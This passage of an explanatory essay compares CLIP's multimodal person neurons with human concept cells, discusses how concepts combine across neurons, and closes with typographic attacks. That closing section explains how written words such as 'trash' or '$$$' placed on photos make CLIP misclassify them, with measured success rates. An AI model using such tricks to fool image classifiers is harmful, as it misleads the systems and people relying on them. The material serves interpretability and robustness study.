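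Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents them with a combination of neurons, often ones for related subjects. For example, the Trump neuron's weak response to Pence is part of how CLIP represents Pence. The layer has only about 2,560 neurons, so it could have a separate neuron for at most that many people, and only if it had none for places, emotions or anything else.

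Which people get a neuron depends partly on chance and varies between models. People seem more likely to get one if they appear often in the training data and provoke strong reactions. The data dates from 2019, and Goh and colleagues think data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well. Trump is the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. Their most careful test of a person neuron was on Trump's, the one most likely to appear, so the result may not hold for other person neurons.

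### Cells for celebrities

The idea that the brain might have a cell for each familiar person is older than any evidence for it. In 1967 the neuroscientist Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells that respond to complex things such as a particular face. Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin, who taught at MIT, told students about a fictional surgeon who cured a man of an obsession with his mother by removing several thousand "mother cells" from his brain, and then studied grandmother cells. The name "grandmother cell" stuck, mostly as a joke or as an example of a theory too crude to be true. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, both ideas were hard to test until researchers could record from individual cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming memories.

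In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight patients with severe epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, and chose their locations on medical grounds alone. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each person or thing whose picture had produced a response. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

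The researchers recorded 993 signals. Of these, 343 appeared to come from one cell each, and the other 650 each came from several neighbouring cells that the researchers could not separate. To count as a response, a signal's activity had to exceed its average before the picture appeared by five standard deviations. 132 signals responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures.

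The best-known cell responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80 pictures, including ones of her with Brad Pitt. To score such a cell, the researchers gradually lowered a threshold on its response and plotted the share of Aniston pictures above the threshold (the hit rate, or recall) against the share of other pictures above it (the false-positive rate). The area under this curve is the chance that a random picture of Aniston produces a stronger response than a random picture of something else. It is 0.5 if the responses carry no information about her and 1 if they separate the pictures perfectly, as they did here. The researchers called a signal invariant if its area was larger than the areas for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Of the 132 responsive signals, 51 passed, with a median area of 0.94, and 38 of those 51 were for a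 person.

Unlike the plot for the Trump neuron, this measure takes account of misses. But it is a weak test for rare false alarms, because there were so few other pictures. A cell that responds to 3.7% of all pictures has about a 5% chance of not responding to any of 80 random ones. The Aniston cell turned out to respond to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow as well.

Another cell responded to photographs and a drawing of the actress Halle Berry, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and to her written name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. The researchers tested written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and eight signals responded both to a person or object and to the matching name. A signal from several cells responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and to the words "Sydney Opera". The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response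 matched what the patient believed the picture showed.

In 2009 the group added spoken names to its tests. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes the group's description of a cell that responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, to her written name, and to her name spoken by a computer. The cell responded more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another cell responded to Saddam Hussein in all three forms and to nothing else in the test. Researchers now call such cells "concept cells".

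### The sampling argument

The researchers' success in finding the Aniston cell is evidence that it is not a grandmother cell. They could record from only a few dozen of the roughly one billion cells in this part of the brain, and they had time to show about a hundred pictures. If each cell responded to only one thing, they should almost never have shown the right picture for a cell they were recording.

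Suppose a person can recognise 10,000 things and each cell responds to exactly one. In a session with 42 signals and 88 pictures, there are 42 × 88 = 3,696 chances of a response, each with probability 1 in 10,000, so a rough estimate is 0.4 responses per session. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, report an average of 7.9 responsive signals per session of about this size. Having many cells for each thing wouldn't change the estimate. A billion cells would allow 100,000 for each thing, but any given cell would still respond to only one thing in 10,000. Signals that mix several cells do raise the count, but they would have to mix about 20 cells each, on average, to explain the difference.

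Waydo and colleagues turned this reasoning into an estimate. Let a be the fraction of things to which a cell responds, and assume at first that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If a cell responds to s out of S pictures, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

f(a) = (S + 1) · C(S, s) · aˢ (1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, the curve peaks at 1%. The same would be true of a perfect grandmother cell whose one subject happened to be in the set, so a single cell can't settle the matter. Waydo and colleagues therefore derived a version for many cells recorded together, including those that responded to nothing, and applied it to 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with 11 patients.

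Their best estimate was that a cell responds to 0.54% of things, with a likely range of 0.2% to 1%. If the region has a billion cells, a typical picture activates about 5 million of them. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each cell responds to about 50 to 150. That is far more than a grandmother cell would respond to, but the code is still far sparser than one in which half the cells respond to any given thing.

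The model comes close on the number of pictures that produced a response (17.9 predicted, 16.4 found), but it predicts that 15.9 signals per session would respond, about twice the actual 7.9. Waydo and colleagues assumed that every cell responds to the same fraction of stimuli. The mismatch suggests that many cells respond to very few stimuli and a minority respond to more than the average.

They consider their estimate an upper bound, because electrodes miss cells that stay silent throughout a session, and the pictures showed people and places the patients knew, which may produce more responses than unfamiliar ones. Later estimates were lower. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, cite a 2008 analysis by Quian Quiroga's group that puts the figure at about two cells in a thousand, or 2 million per object. Zimmer (2009), in *Discover*, reports one in a thousand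 and "a few dozen" images per cell. Plaut and McClelland still give a range of 50 to 150 things per cell with the 2008 figure, but two in a thousand would give 20 to 60 on the same assumptions.

All these numbers depend on what the cells are for. Waydo and colleagues point out that the cells might signal that something is familiar or recently seen, in a memory system that tracks only a few hundred things at a time. In that case, a cell might respond to just one or a few of them. The argument rules out one thing per cell only if the cells together represent thousands of things.

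### A defence of grandmother cells

Quian Quiroga and colleagues never claimed to have found grandmother cells. Some of the signals they recorded responded to two people, and they suspected that the others would have responded to more people if there had been time to show more pictures.

In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers counts himself among the few researchers who take grandmother cells seriously, and thinks others dismiss them too easily. On his account, a grandmother cell responds most strongly to one familiar person, object or word, and may respond less to similar ones. The brain identifies the person when the cell's activity passes some threshold. The theory covers only familiar things, so it doesn't require a cell for every face. Bowers therefore rejects a well-known 2017 study of monkeys as evidence against it. In that study, about 200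 cells jointly represented the features of human faces, but the monkeys didn't know the people, so the theory would not predict a cell for each.

This definition allows for the Kudrow response and would also allow for CLIP's response to Pence, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Plaut and McClelland note that even in a model with exactly one unit per word, the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue". We would therefore expect weak responses to related things whether a cell has one meaning or takes part in many patterns. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the idea, adds that showing that grandmother cells are possible is not enough to establish that they exist.

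Bowers had also suggested that the 50 to 150 things to which a cell responds might all be versions of the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that this misreads the estimate, because *a* is the share of *distinct* things to which a cell responds. If each cell responded to only one distinct thing, and *a* were at least 0.2%, there could be at most 1/0.002 = 500 things in all, and people recognise far more than that. Their reply is convincing if the cells help recognise things in general, but if the cells track only what is currently in memory, 500 is not obviously too few.

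Plaut and McClelland think that Bowers's claim is about where knowledge is stored, and that recordings of activity can't settle it. Deleting the unit for "time" from the word model would stop the model from treating "time" as a word. The fact that a cell is active when Aniston appears doesn't show that removing the cell would have a similar effect.

For a CLIP neuron to identify Trump in Bowers's sense, most pictures of him must pass an activation threshold that few other pictures pass. The neuron would then have both high recall and high precision at that threshold. The Trump neuron has high precision above 30 standard deviations. The data on people at microphones make it plausible that a threshold meeting both conditions exists for clear photographs of his face, but they don't establish this for pictures of him in general.

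### Newer recordings

*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most recent recordings. The researchers showed 17 epilepsy patients 100 to 150 pictures each, chose up to twelve that produced responses, and made them into a short illustrated story for the patient to learn. Of 1,415 signals, 339 responded to at least one picture in the tests before and after learning. The researchers excluded 25 that responded to more than one picture. Of the remaining 314, 86 also responded to the matching written name.

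Each of these cells therefore responds to "exactly one" picture partly because of the selection, and the story had at most twelve pictures. Conversely, Niediek and colleagues note that any of the unresponsive cells might have proved to be a concept cell if they had shown the right picture. Their most interesting result is that concept cells in the hippocampus and the neighbouring amygdala became more active while patients recalled the cell's subject, before any picture of it appeared. During deep sleep that night, the cells for the story became active together again, though not in the order of the story.

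Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) dispute that such cells respond to identity. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, they report recordings of 3,581 cells in 19 patients and argue that such cells respond to faces that share visual features. On this view, a cell covers a region in a space of possible faces, and a celebrity's face activates the cell if it falls within that region.

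Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, object that Cao and colleagues showed each picture only once and counted anything two standard deviations above baseline as a response, which could produce many false positives. They also think the responses came too late to reflect visual processing, at 438 milliseconds for cells that responded to a single person. As a counterexample, they describe a cell that responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. The cell also responded to Dolph Lundgren, who looks nothing like Mr. T but also played an opponent in the *Rocky* films. It did not respond to the films' star, Sylvester Stallone.

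We can't tell from one cell how most cells behave, and some cells may well follow features while others follow associations. But facial features can't easily explain why a cell responds to a written name, and the same reasoning applies to CLIP's person neurons. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reports that populations of hippocampal cells represent five broad visual categories in a distributed way. This is compatible with concept cells, because the brain may code individual people differently from broad categories.

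### Comparing CLIP with the hippocampus

In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP directly with the human hippocampus. They used functional MRI scans of five people who had each seen the same 50 pictures 35 times. These scans measure activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many cells.

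There is no obvious way to match a voxel with a CLIP neuron, so the researchers compared which pictures produced similar responses in the brain and in each network. For each pair of pictures, they calculated how different the brain's responses were (one minus their correlation), which gave a 50 by 50 table. They made the same kind of table for each network and measured how well it agreed with the brain's. Agreement is high when the pairs of pictures that produce similar responses in the hippocampus also produce similar activity in the network.

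The hippocampus tables from different people's brains had an average correlation of −0.012, indistinguishable from zero, so there was at first no shared pattern for the networks to explain. When Choksi and colleagues kept only the 30 most strongly activated voxels, the tables agreed above chance, but CLIP and an ordinary ResNet trained only on pictures did not differ significantly in how well they matched them. After grouping the networks, they found that those trained on pictures together with text or sound matched the hippocampus better than those trained only on pictures or only on text.

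Two of the multimodal networks had learned from a much smaller dataset than CLIP's, so the group's advantage probably did not come only from more data. But the researchers compared every network with the same five brains, and adding networks doesn't make up for having few people. The pictures also came from ImageNet categories, so the study did not test responses to particular people. A more basic reason for caution, according to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, is that neighbouring cells in this region usually respond to unrelated things, so a voxel's total activity hides what each cell responds to. The result modestly supports a resemblance between multimodal networks and the hippocampus, but it is not evidence that person neurons match concept cells.

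### Where the comparison breaks down

Like concept cells in the human brain, CLIP's person neurons respond to the same person in photographs, drawings and written words, a similarity that struck Goh and colleagues. Both also respond, more weakly, to some associated people. The team could not find a CLIP neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but a neuron for *Friends* responds to her.

The associations probably have different origins. CLIP's come from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures and stay fixed once training ends. Concept cells seem to form theirs from one person's experience, and Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that a cell can begin responding to a new picture within hours if the patient learns to pair it with the cell's usual subject. They stress that the Aniston cell responded to Kudrow but not to the rest of the *Friends* cast. A topic neuron in CLIP would be more likely to respond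 to the whole cast.

Concept cells also differ in function from CLIP's person neurons. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally. Concept cells become active about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, and can also become active during recall, with no picture present. They seem to matter more for remembering a person than for recognising one. In the ResNet versions of CLIP, by contrast, the image vector depends entirely on the layer that contains the Trump neuron, and that neuron becomes active only in response to a picture.

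On the estimates above, the brain and CLIP also differ in redundancy. Several million brain cells would respond to a familiar person, so losing one would hardly matter. The same fractions of CLIP's layer, 0.2% to 0.54%, would be 5 to 14 neurons. Some of those may be neurons for related topics, as with Pence, so CLIP's response to a person could depend heavily or only slightly on that person's neuron.

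Researchers can read all 2,560 or so neurons in CLIP for as many pictures as they like, so they can measure recall and count the neurons that respond to a person. Neuroscientists have to infer such numbers from a few dozen signals and a hundred pictures. Researchers can also silence CLIP's Trump neuron, much as the surgeon does to neurons in Lettvin's story, but Goh and colleagues do not report having tried this.

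## Concepts that have no neuron of their own

CLIP can often recognise San Francisco in a photograph, although it seems to have no San Francisco neuron. Staff at OpenAI discovered this ability when they ran their own photos through the model, which sometimes identified even the neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. They looked for a neuron for the city but did not find one. They also calculated which neurons contributed to recognising it, but these did not form a simple combination such as "California" plus "city". They suspect that the layer represents the city by a direction that combines neurons, or by a manifold, a curved surface on which nearby points might correspond to nearby places. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have since found both kinds of representation in other networks.

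### How well CLIP knows places

Two tests give better evidence than a few personal photos that CLIP can tell where a picture was taken. Radford and colleagues used CLIP to find the most similar picture among a million with known coordinates, then copied its position. On an established test, this did about as well as several systems built for the purpose, though not as well as the best. *G^3* (2022) trained a linear classifier on the frozen output of RN50x16, a larger ResNet version of CLIP, to name the country in a Street View picture. It was right 60.8% of the time, against 43.4% for copying the answer from the most similar picture. A linear classifier computes one weighted sum per country, so a country can have a usable direction in CLIP's output without having its own neuron.

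CLIP does worse within a city. In *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used 9,085 street-view pictures from eight parts of Greater Los Angeles. A CLIP transformer that had to choose among the eight names was right 39.03% of the time. When they replaced the names with descriptions of typical buildings, plants and streets, it still scored 36.24%, so most of its success may come from general scenery. A linear classifier on the frozen output reached only 38.52%, while retraining the whole image encoder gave 82.10%. That last figure overstates the retrained model's ability, because four in five test pictures were taken within 50 metres of a training picture. Lee and colleagues caution that the frozen classifier's low score doesn't prove that the output lacks information about location. OpenAI's staff may have had better results because people tend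 to photograph distinctive views.

Several CLIP neurons could help represent San Francisco. Besides the West Coast neuron, Goh and colleagues found an entrepreneurship neuron that responds weakly to California on a map, and an angel neuron that responds to California and to the written words "Los Angeles". A sum of neurons for the West Coast, start-up companies, fog and suspension bridges might identify the city well even if the combination looked arbitrary. Not finding a neat sum therefore doesn't establish whether CLIP uses five neurons for San Francisco or five hundred.

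### A weight for every neuron

To see which neurons matter for a given sentence, Goh and colleagues used a simplified formula for the score that CLIP gives to a picture and a caption:

score ≈ x_imgᵀ W x_text / ( ‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖ )

Here x_img lists the activations of the about 2,560 neurons in the last convolutional layer, x_text is the caption's vector, and W is a fixed matrix. The denominator adjusts for the lengths of the two vectors. When one picture is compared with several captions, ‖x_img‖ is the same for each, so it doesn't affect which caption scores highest.

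Multiplying W by x_text gives one weight per neuron. Each neuron then adds its activation times its weight to the numerator. If a caption gives three neurons the weights 2, 1 and −1, and a picture activates them at 3, 4 and 1, they contribute 6, 4 and −1, for a total of 9. Researchers can therefore use any sentence as a classifier and inspect each neuron's contribution.

The formula is only approximate because CLIP's attention pooling weights positions differently from picture to picture, which no fixed matrix can reproduce. If every position had the same activations, the pooling step would reduce to a fixed matrix plus a constant, because the weights add up to one, but in real photographs the activations vary by position. Goh and colleagues concede that the approximation is "somewhat extreme" but think it captures the structure that matters.

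Other evidence also suggests that concepts roughly add up in this layer. Goh and colleagues took the layer's activity for a picture of the word "King", subtracted the activity for "Man" and added the activity for "Woman". The result matched "Queen". Such sums worked in some cases, but only after they masked the neurons that respond to spelling. Sums can also produce unexpected associations. A combination of the neurons that respond to Russia on a map responded strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that white nationalists in the United States had adopted.

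### Jealousy as success plus grumpiness

English has far more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, yet CLIP can match pictures to many of the rarer words. Goh and colleagues took a published list of emotion words, put each word into three sentences such as "i am feeling jealous", and calculated the neuron weights for every sentence. They then trained a sparse classifier to identify the emotion from those neuron weights, using a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's own weights to zero. This left the few neurons that best distinguish each emotion from the rest. They manually removed the neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of adjacent letters or words).

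The combination for "jealous" is a success neuron plus a grumpiness neuron, which is close to a definition of jealousy. "Bored" is relaxed plus grumpy, "surprised" is celebration plus shock, and "intimate" is a soft smile plus a heart minus sickness. Some combinations include neurons that mainly respond to other things, such as a lightning neuron in "powerful" and a prison neuron in "persecuted". Others are troubling, such as "confident", which includes a neuron for overweight people, and "pressured", which includes one for Asian culture.

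Because the formula is approximate, the team checked it with an intervention. For each of these emotion equations, they raised the activation of the neuron with the largest weight while CLIP processed a blank image, and found that the score for the emotion word rose. This is good evidence that the weight has the right sign, but weaker evidence for the sum, because they raised only the top neuron of each equation. Raising the success neuron's activation might increase the score for "proud" as much as for "jealous". To test the sum, they would have had to raise success and grumpiness separately and then together, and check whether "jealous" scored higher than the other emotion words only when both were high. A blank image is also an easy case for the formula, since all its positions look nearly alike.

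The equations are short partly because the method leaves out whatever all emotion words have in common, such as a visible face, and uses a penalty to remove other neurons. "Success plus grumpy" therefore describes what separates jealousy from other emotions in CLIP, but a picture's full score for "jealous" depends on many more neurons.

Goh and colleagues also described every emotion word's neuron weights as a mixture of a few shared patterns. When they used two patterns, these roughly matched pleasantness and intensity, two standard dimensions of emotion in psychology. When they used seven, the patterns came close to a standard list of basic emotions, except that a group of words about affection, including "loving" and "lonely", replaced disgust. This structure may come mostly from CLIP's text encoder, because the weights were calculated from sentences alone.

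### Three neurons per class

ImageNet's labelled photographs allow a more direct test of how well a few neurons can classify images. Goh and colleagues trained a sparse linear classifier on the layer's activations, using an average of three neurons for each of the 1,000 classes. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of photographs, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

Many classes share neurons. A bird neuron counts as evidence for bald eagles, magpies, albatrosses and jays, and a string instrument neuron does the same for violins and banjos. An underwater neuron supports classes that have little in common except water. Goh and colleagues note that much of this sharing roughly follows WordNet, the database of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes, although CLIP never trained on WordNet.

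The result shows that single neurons in this layer carry a lot of usable information. It also suggests why CLIP doesn't need a neuron for every concept, because there are about 2.8 billion ways to choose three neurons out of 2,560. Most of those trios would be useless or nearly duplicate others, but even a tiny fraction would far exceed the number of neurons.

But 56.4% is poor for CLIP. RN50x16 gets 70.7% of ImageNet pictures right on its first guess, a much harder test, without any training on the labels. Three neurons may be enough to tell a dog from a violin, but a general bird neuron supports the labels "magpie" and "jay" equally, so the finer distinctions must depend on activity that the small classifier ignores. We can't tell from this one figure whether closing most of the gap would take ten neurons per class or hundreds, or how well three random directions would have done. And since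 the researchers trained the classifier themselves, its accuracy shows what information is available in the neurons, which may differ from what CLIP uses when it matches captions.

### Neurons with two meanings

Combining neurons also makes ambiguous neurons less of a problem, such as the 18% that Goh and colleagues judged polysemantic. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. If a caption about Philadelphia gives weight to this neuron and to one for the United States, a picture of Manila will activate only the first. Oikarinen and Weng recommend describing every neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which is the reverse of describing a concept as a weighted sum of neurons.

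The Philadelphia neuron is odd because its meanings are related only by spelling. The team found others like it, including one that responds to Christmas and "ass" and another that responds to actors and velociraptors. They call such neurons "conjoined", meaning that the concepts overlap superficially in one facet, here the written word, and extend from there into unrelated subjects. A more ordinary polysemantic neuron in the older classifier InceptionV1 responds to cars and cat heads. Feature visualization produced a complete cat's head with whiskers as well as the chrome and corners of a car, so the team concluded that the neuron detects two separate things rather than something they share, such as a likeness between headlights and eyes.

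Goh and colleagues offer several explanations for conjoined neurons. These neurons may be left over from early in training, when CLIP couldn't yet tell similar words apart. The words may still be hard to distinguish in some pictures, for instance when the letters are very large. Sharing a neuron may also be an efficient way to store more concepts, as in superposition. The researchers also don't rule out coincidence, since each concept has many facets that could happen to overlap with another's.

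Superposition explains why one neuron might represent two things that rarely occur together, but it doesn't obviously explain why their spellings would be similar. The leftover theory explains the similar spellings and fits the fact that the layer still has neurons for spelling itself. One such neuron, for "-ing", responds to a word roughly according to how many letters would have to change to turn it into the string that activates the neuron most. Researchers could test the theory by examining copies of CLIP saved during training. They could also test whether the similar spellings are a coincidence by checking whether the concepts in polysemantic neurons are spelled more alike than randomly paired concepts.

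### Splitting a neuron by attention head

Goh and colleagues' formula gives each neuron a single weight per caption. Bu and Gandelsman include the attention heads that this formula leaves out. They studied RN50x16, which has roughly 3,000 neurons in its last convolutional layer and 48 heads in the pooling step that follows, or about 147,000 neuron-head pairs. Within one head, a neuron always moves the image vector along the same line. Its total effect is the sum over all 48 heads, and the direction of that sum can change from picture to picture. Suppose there are only two heads, and a butterfly neuron's fixed vectors in them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the first head attends mostly to the butterfly and the second mostly to the background, the neuron may add (3, 1) to the image vector. If the attention is reversed in another picture, the same neuron may add (1, 3).

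To measure how much these changes matter, Bu and Gandelsman recorded each neuron's contribution for 1,000 pictures and found the direction along which it varied most. They replaced each contribution with its average plus the component along that direction, and tested CLIP on ImageNet without further training. They repeated the test with several directions per neuron, with one direction per neuron-head pair, and on a larger model, RN50x64.

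| Contribution rebuilt from | Accuracy, RN50x16 | Accuracy, RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0% | not given |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |

The perfect score for pairs is expected, because each pair's contribution already lies on a line. The results for whole neurons are more informative, because a neuron in RN50x16 could in principle push the image vector in 48 unrelated directions. Keeping only one direction per neuron loses 3.8 points of accuracy, and keeping four loses almost none. Treating a neuron as having one meaning is therefore a decent approximation. It is a better approximation in CLIP's transformers, where Gandelsman and colleagues found that a single direction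 describes each neuron's effect through the later heads well.

Splitting a neuron by attention head can also reveal finer meanings. Bu and Gandelsman found that the neuron-head pair whose direction is closest to the text "butterfly" is neuron 624 with head 21. The neuron contributes most to pictures of butterflies, while the pair contributes most to pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. Head 21 as a whole has no evident connection with butterflies. A pair should respond to a subset of what its neuron responds to, because the neuron supplies the activity and the head only selects positions. The label "butterfly clothing" comes from the pair's top pictures, but the pair's direction is much closer to the text "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". The pair therefore seems to add the idea of a butterfly to the image vector, mainly when the butterfly is on clothes.

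The researchers found similar sub-concepts in all six neurons they inspected. They drew the six from 30 neurons that each matched some English word well, so the average neuron may not divide into sub-concepts as neatly.

Many neuron-head pairs remain polysemantic. Even among the top pictures for neuron 624 and head 21, one doesn't fit. Bu and Gandelsman measured how similar each component's ten top pictures were to one another and found many more tight groups among pairs than among neurons. But they compared counts, and there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so there could be more tight groups among pairs even if splitting made no difference to the typical neuron. Splitting by head also can't always separate a neuron's concepts. If a neuron responds to both Philadelphia and Philip, a head that attends to written words will pick up both.

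Another approach splits a unit by what feeds into it. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) collected the inputs that most strongly activated a unit and calculated how much each channel of the previous layer contributed. They grouped inputs with similar contributions and gave each group its own share of the unit's incoming weights. The shares add up to the original weights, so the network's output stays the same. In DINOv2, an image transformer trained without captions, splitting raised a score for the similarity of each unit's top images from 36.2 to 64.9. The units split there were values that the network adds to its residual stream. The architecture doesn't make that stream's axes special, so we would expect those units to be mixed. Splitting may help less with CLIP's ReLU neurons.

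### Few neurons, but more than one

The emotion equations and the small ImageNet classifier suggest that CLIP's code falls between one neuron per concept and a pattern spread over the whole layer. In such a code, a concept's direction has a few large weights, and the same neurons contribute to many concepts. This is close to what Elhage and colleagues call partial basis alignment, except that the remaining weights are small instead of zero.

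Even concepts that have their own neuron appear to be represented partly by other neurons. In *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) chose ten neurons in RN50x4 with nearly perfect selectivity scores, including the Trump neuron, and silenced or doubled each one while CLIP processed pictures of its subject. The effects on the image vector differed widely. On average, the interventions moved the vector by about 9% of its length for a mushroom neuron, 33% for the Trump neuron and 37% for a fashion-model neuron (calculated from Bocini's scores, which use a different scale). A third of the vector's length is a lot for one neuron among 2,560, but it leaves much of the representation of Trump to other neurons. Bocini measured only how far the vector moved, so we still don't know how much silencing the neuron weakens the match with Trump's name.

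Bu and Gandelsman's other experiments give mixed evidence on how few neurons are enough. When they kept the most important 20% of neuron-head pairs and replaced the others with their averages, accuracy fell by only about 5%. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave nearly 38 points higher accuracy than keeping the top 10% of neurons with all their heads, which leaves the same number of pairs. The important pairs must therefore be spread over many neurons. Each concept could still rely on only a few neurons, because 1,000 classes that each used a different few would together need much of the layer.

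They also used the pairs to track concepts in a collection of car photographs. The activity of the five pairs closest to each concept's name followed the concept's share of the cars from year to year, with a correlation of 0.85 for yellow cars and 0.71 for convertibles. But when they used pairs to mark which parts of a picture show a given class, 20,000 pairs per class (about one in seven) worked better than 100, with an average overlap with the correct regions of 26.2% against 20.0%. They had expected fewer pairs to work better. A few pairs may be enough to detect something yellow in a picture, but outlining an object takes many more.

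San Francisco could fall anywhere in this range. One could narrow it down by training a sparse classifier, like the one Goh and colleagues used for ImageNet, to distinguish photographs of San Francisco from those of other Californian cities, and finding how many neurons it needs before adding more stops improving its accuracy.

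## How written words mislead CLIP

If someone writes the name of one object on a picture of another, CLIP often classifies the picture by the word. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack and wrote that it works only on models with multimodal neurons. But an attack would succeed just as often in a model that stored the same concepts along directions that don't align with individual neurons, so its success isn't evidence for multimodal neurons.

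### From dollar signs to a piggy bank

OpenAI illustrates the attack with neuron 1330, the finance neuron, which responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Writing that string over a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

The attack exploits the way a classifier scores each class, which is by multiplying each neuron's activation by a weight and adding the results. Suppose there are only two neurons, one for dogs and one for finance. The score for "dog" is twice the dog neuron's activation, and the score for "piggy bank" is twice the finance neuron's activation. A plain photograph of a dog activates the dog neuron at 5 and the finance neuron at 0, so "dog" wins by 10 to 0. Adding dollar signs hides part of the dog, so the dog neuron drops to 4 while the finance neuron rises to 6. "Piggy bank" now wins by 12 to 8, although the dog neuron still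 responds to the dog.

To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and wrote the attack text on each one in the same eight places and the same font. They counted an attack as successful only if the target class became the top answer. Before the attacks, the classifier classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

| Target class | Text added | Pixels changed | Success | How the team found the text |
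|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% | Inspecting neurons |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% | Trying class names |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% | Inspecting neurons |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% | Inspecting neurons |

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports a 97% success rate for its best attacks. The added text pushed nearly every photograph towards "waste container" in particular, which wouldn't happen if it caused mistakes only by hiding part of the picture.

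The classifier initially gave a photograph of a Chihuahua a 17.5% probability of being "Chihuahua" and less than 2% of being "pizza". When the word "pizza" was written on the picture, the probabilities changed to 1.5% for "Chihuahua" and 83.7% for "pizza", shifting the odds between the two classes by a factor of roughly 500 or more.

The success rates in the table are for a linear probe, a classifier trained on CLIP's image features using labelled photographs from ImageNet. Because the probe doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, the attacks can't have worked by matching a written word with the same word in a caption. The probe learned its weights for "waste container" from photographs of waste containers, so the word "trash" must produce some of the same activity as those photographs. But some of the bins may have had writing on them, in which case the probe could have learned to use the word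 directly.

Goh and colleagues also put handwritten labels on a few ordinary objects, such as an apple, and the labels often changed CLIP's classification. An adversarial patch, a printed sticker that an optimisation program designs to fool a classifier, can do the same, but a typographic attack needs only pen and paper.

### Words found with and without neurons

Goh and colleagues found some of their attack words by looking through CLIP's neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to particular text, which gave them "trash", "meow" and "$$$". They found the rest by having a program search all the ImageNet class names and try the short ones, which gave them "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library".

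The second method requires only a list of words and the model's answers. Goh and colleagues could find that the word "rifle" works without knowing whether CLIP has a rifle neuron. A successful attack of this kind is evidence that CLIP can read the word and that reading it affects the classification, but it doesn't show whether one neuron responds to rifles or a thousand neurons do so jointly.

Soon after CLIP's release, Noever and Noever (2021) experimented with words in this way in *Reading Isn't Believing*, but they didn't examine any neurons. When they wrote "bee" on a picture of an apple, CLIP classified it as a bee with more than 98% confidence. The size of the text affected the result. A small "bike" on a picture of a Model T car lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, while a larger "mountain bike" did change it. Competing text also had an effect. "Meat loaf" misled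 CLIP about an empty crossword grid, but when other words filled the background, it had to be in larger type. These are single examples, so we can't tell from them how often each effect occurs.

CLIP also answered "bee" when the word on the apple was "beetle". That might be because both are insects or because "beetle" starts with "bee". To separate these explanations, Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, built word pairs, some similar only in meaning and others only in spelling. Spelling can't explain the words that Goh and colleagues found by inspecting neurons, because "meow" and "$$$" look nothing like "Siamese cat" and "piggy bank". CLIP must have linked them by association, as we would expect if its neurons respond to topics.

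### The Stroop test

In 1935 the psychologist John Ridley Stroop showed that people are slower and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP pictures of this kind and had it choose a colour. CLIP can't spend longer on harder pictures, and it made a lot of errors.

In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 495,000 pictures that varied in font, size and position. On a white background, CLIP chose the written colour 81.1% of the time and the ink colour 16.7% of the time. When the background had a third colour, CLIP chose the written colour 59.5% of the time, the background colour 38.0% and the ink colour 2.4%.

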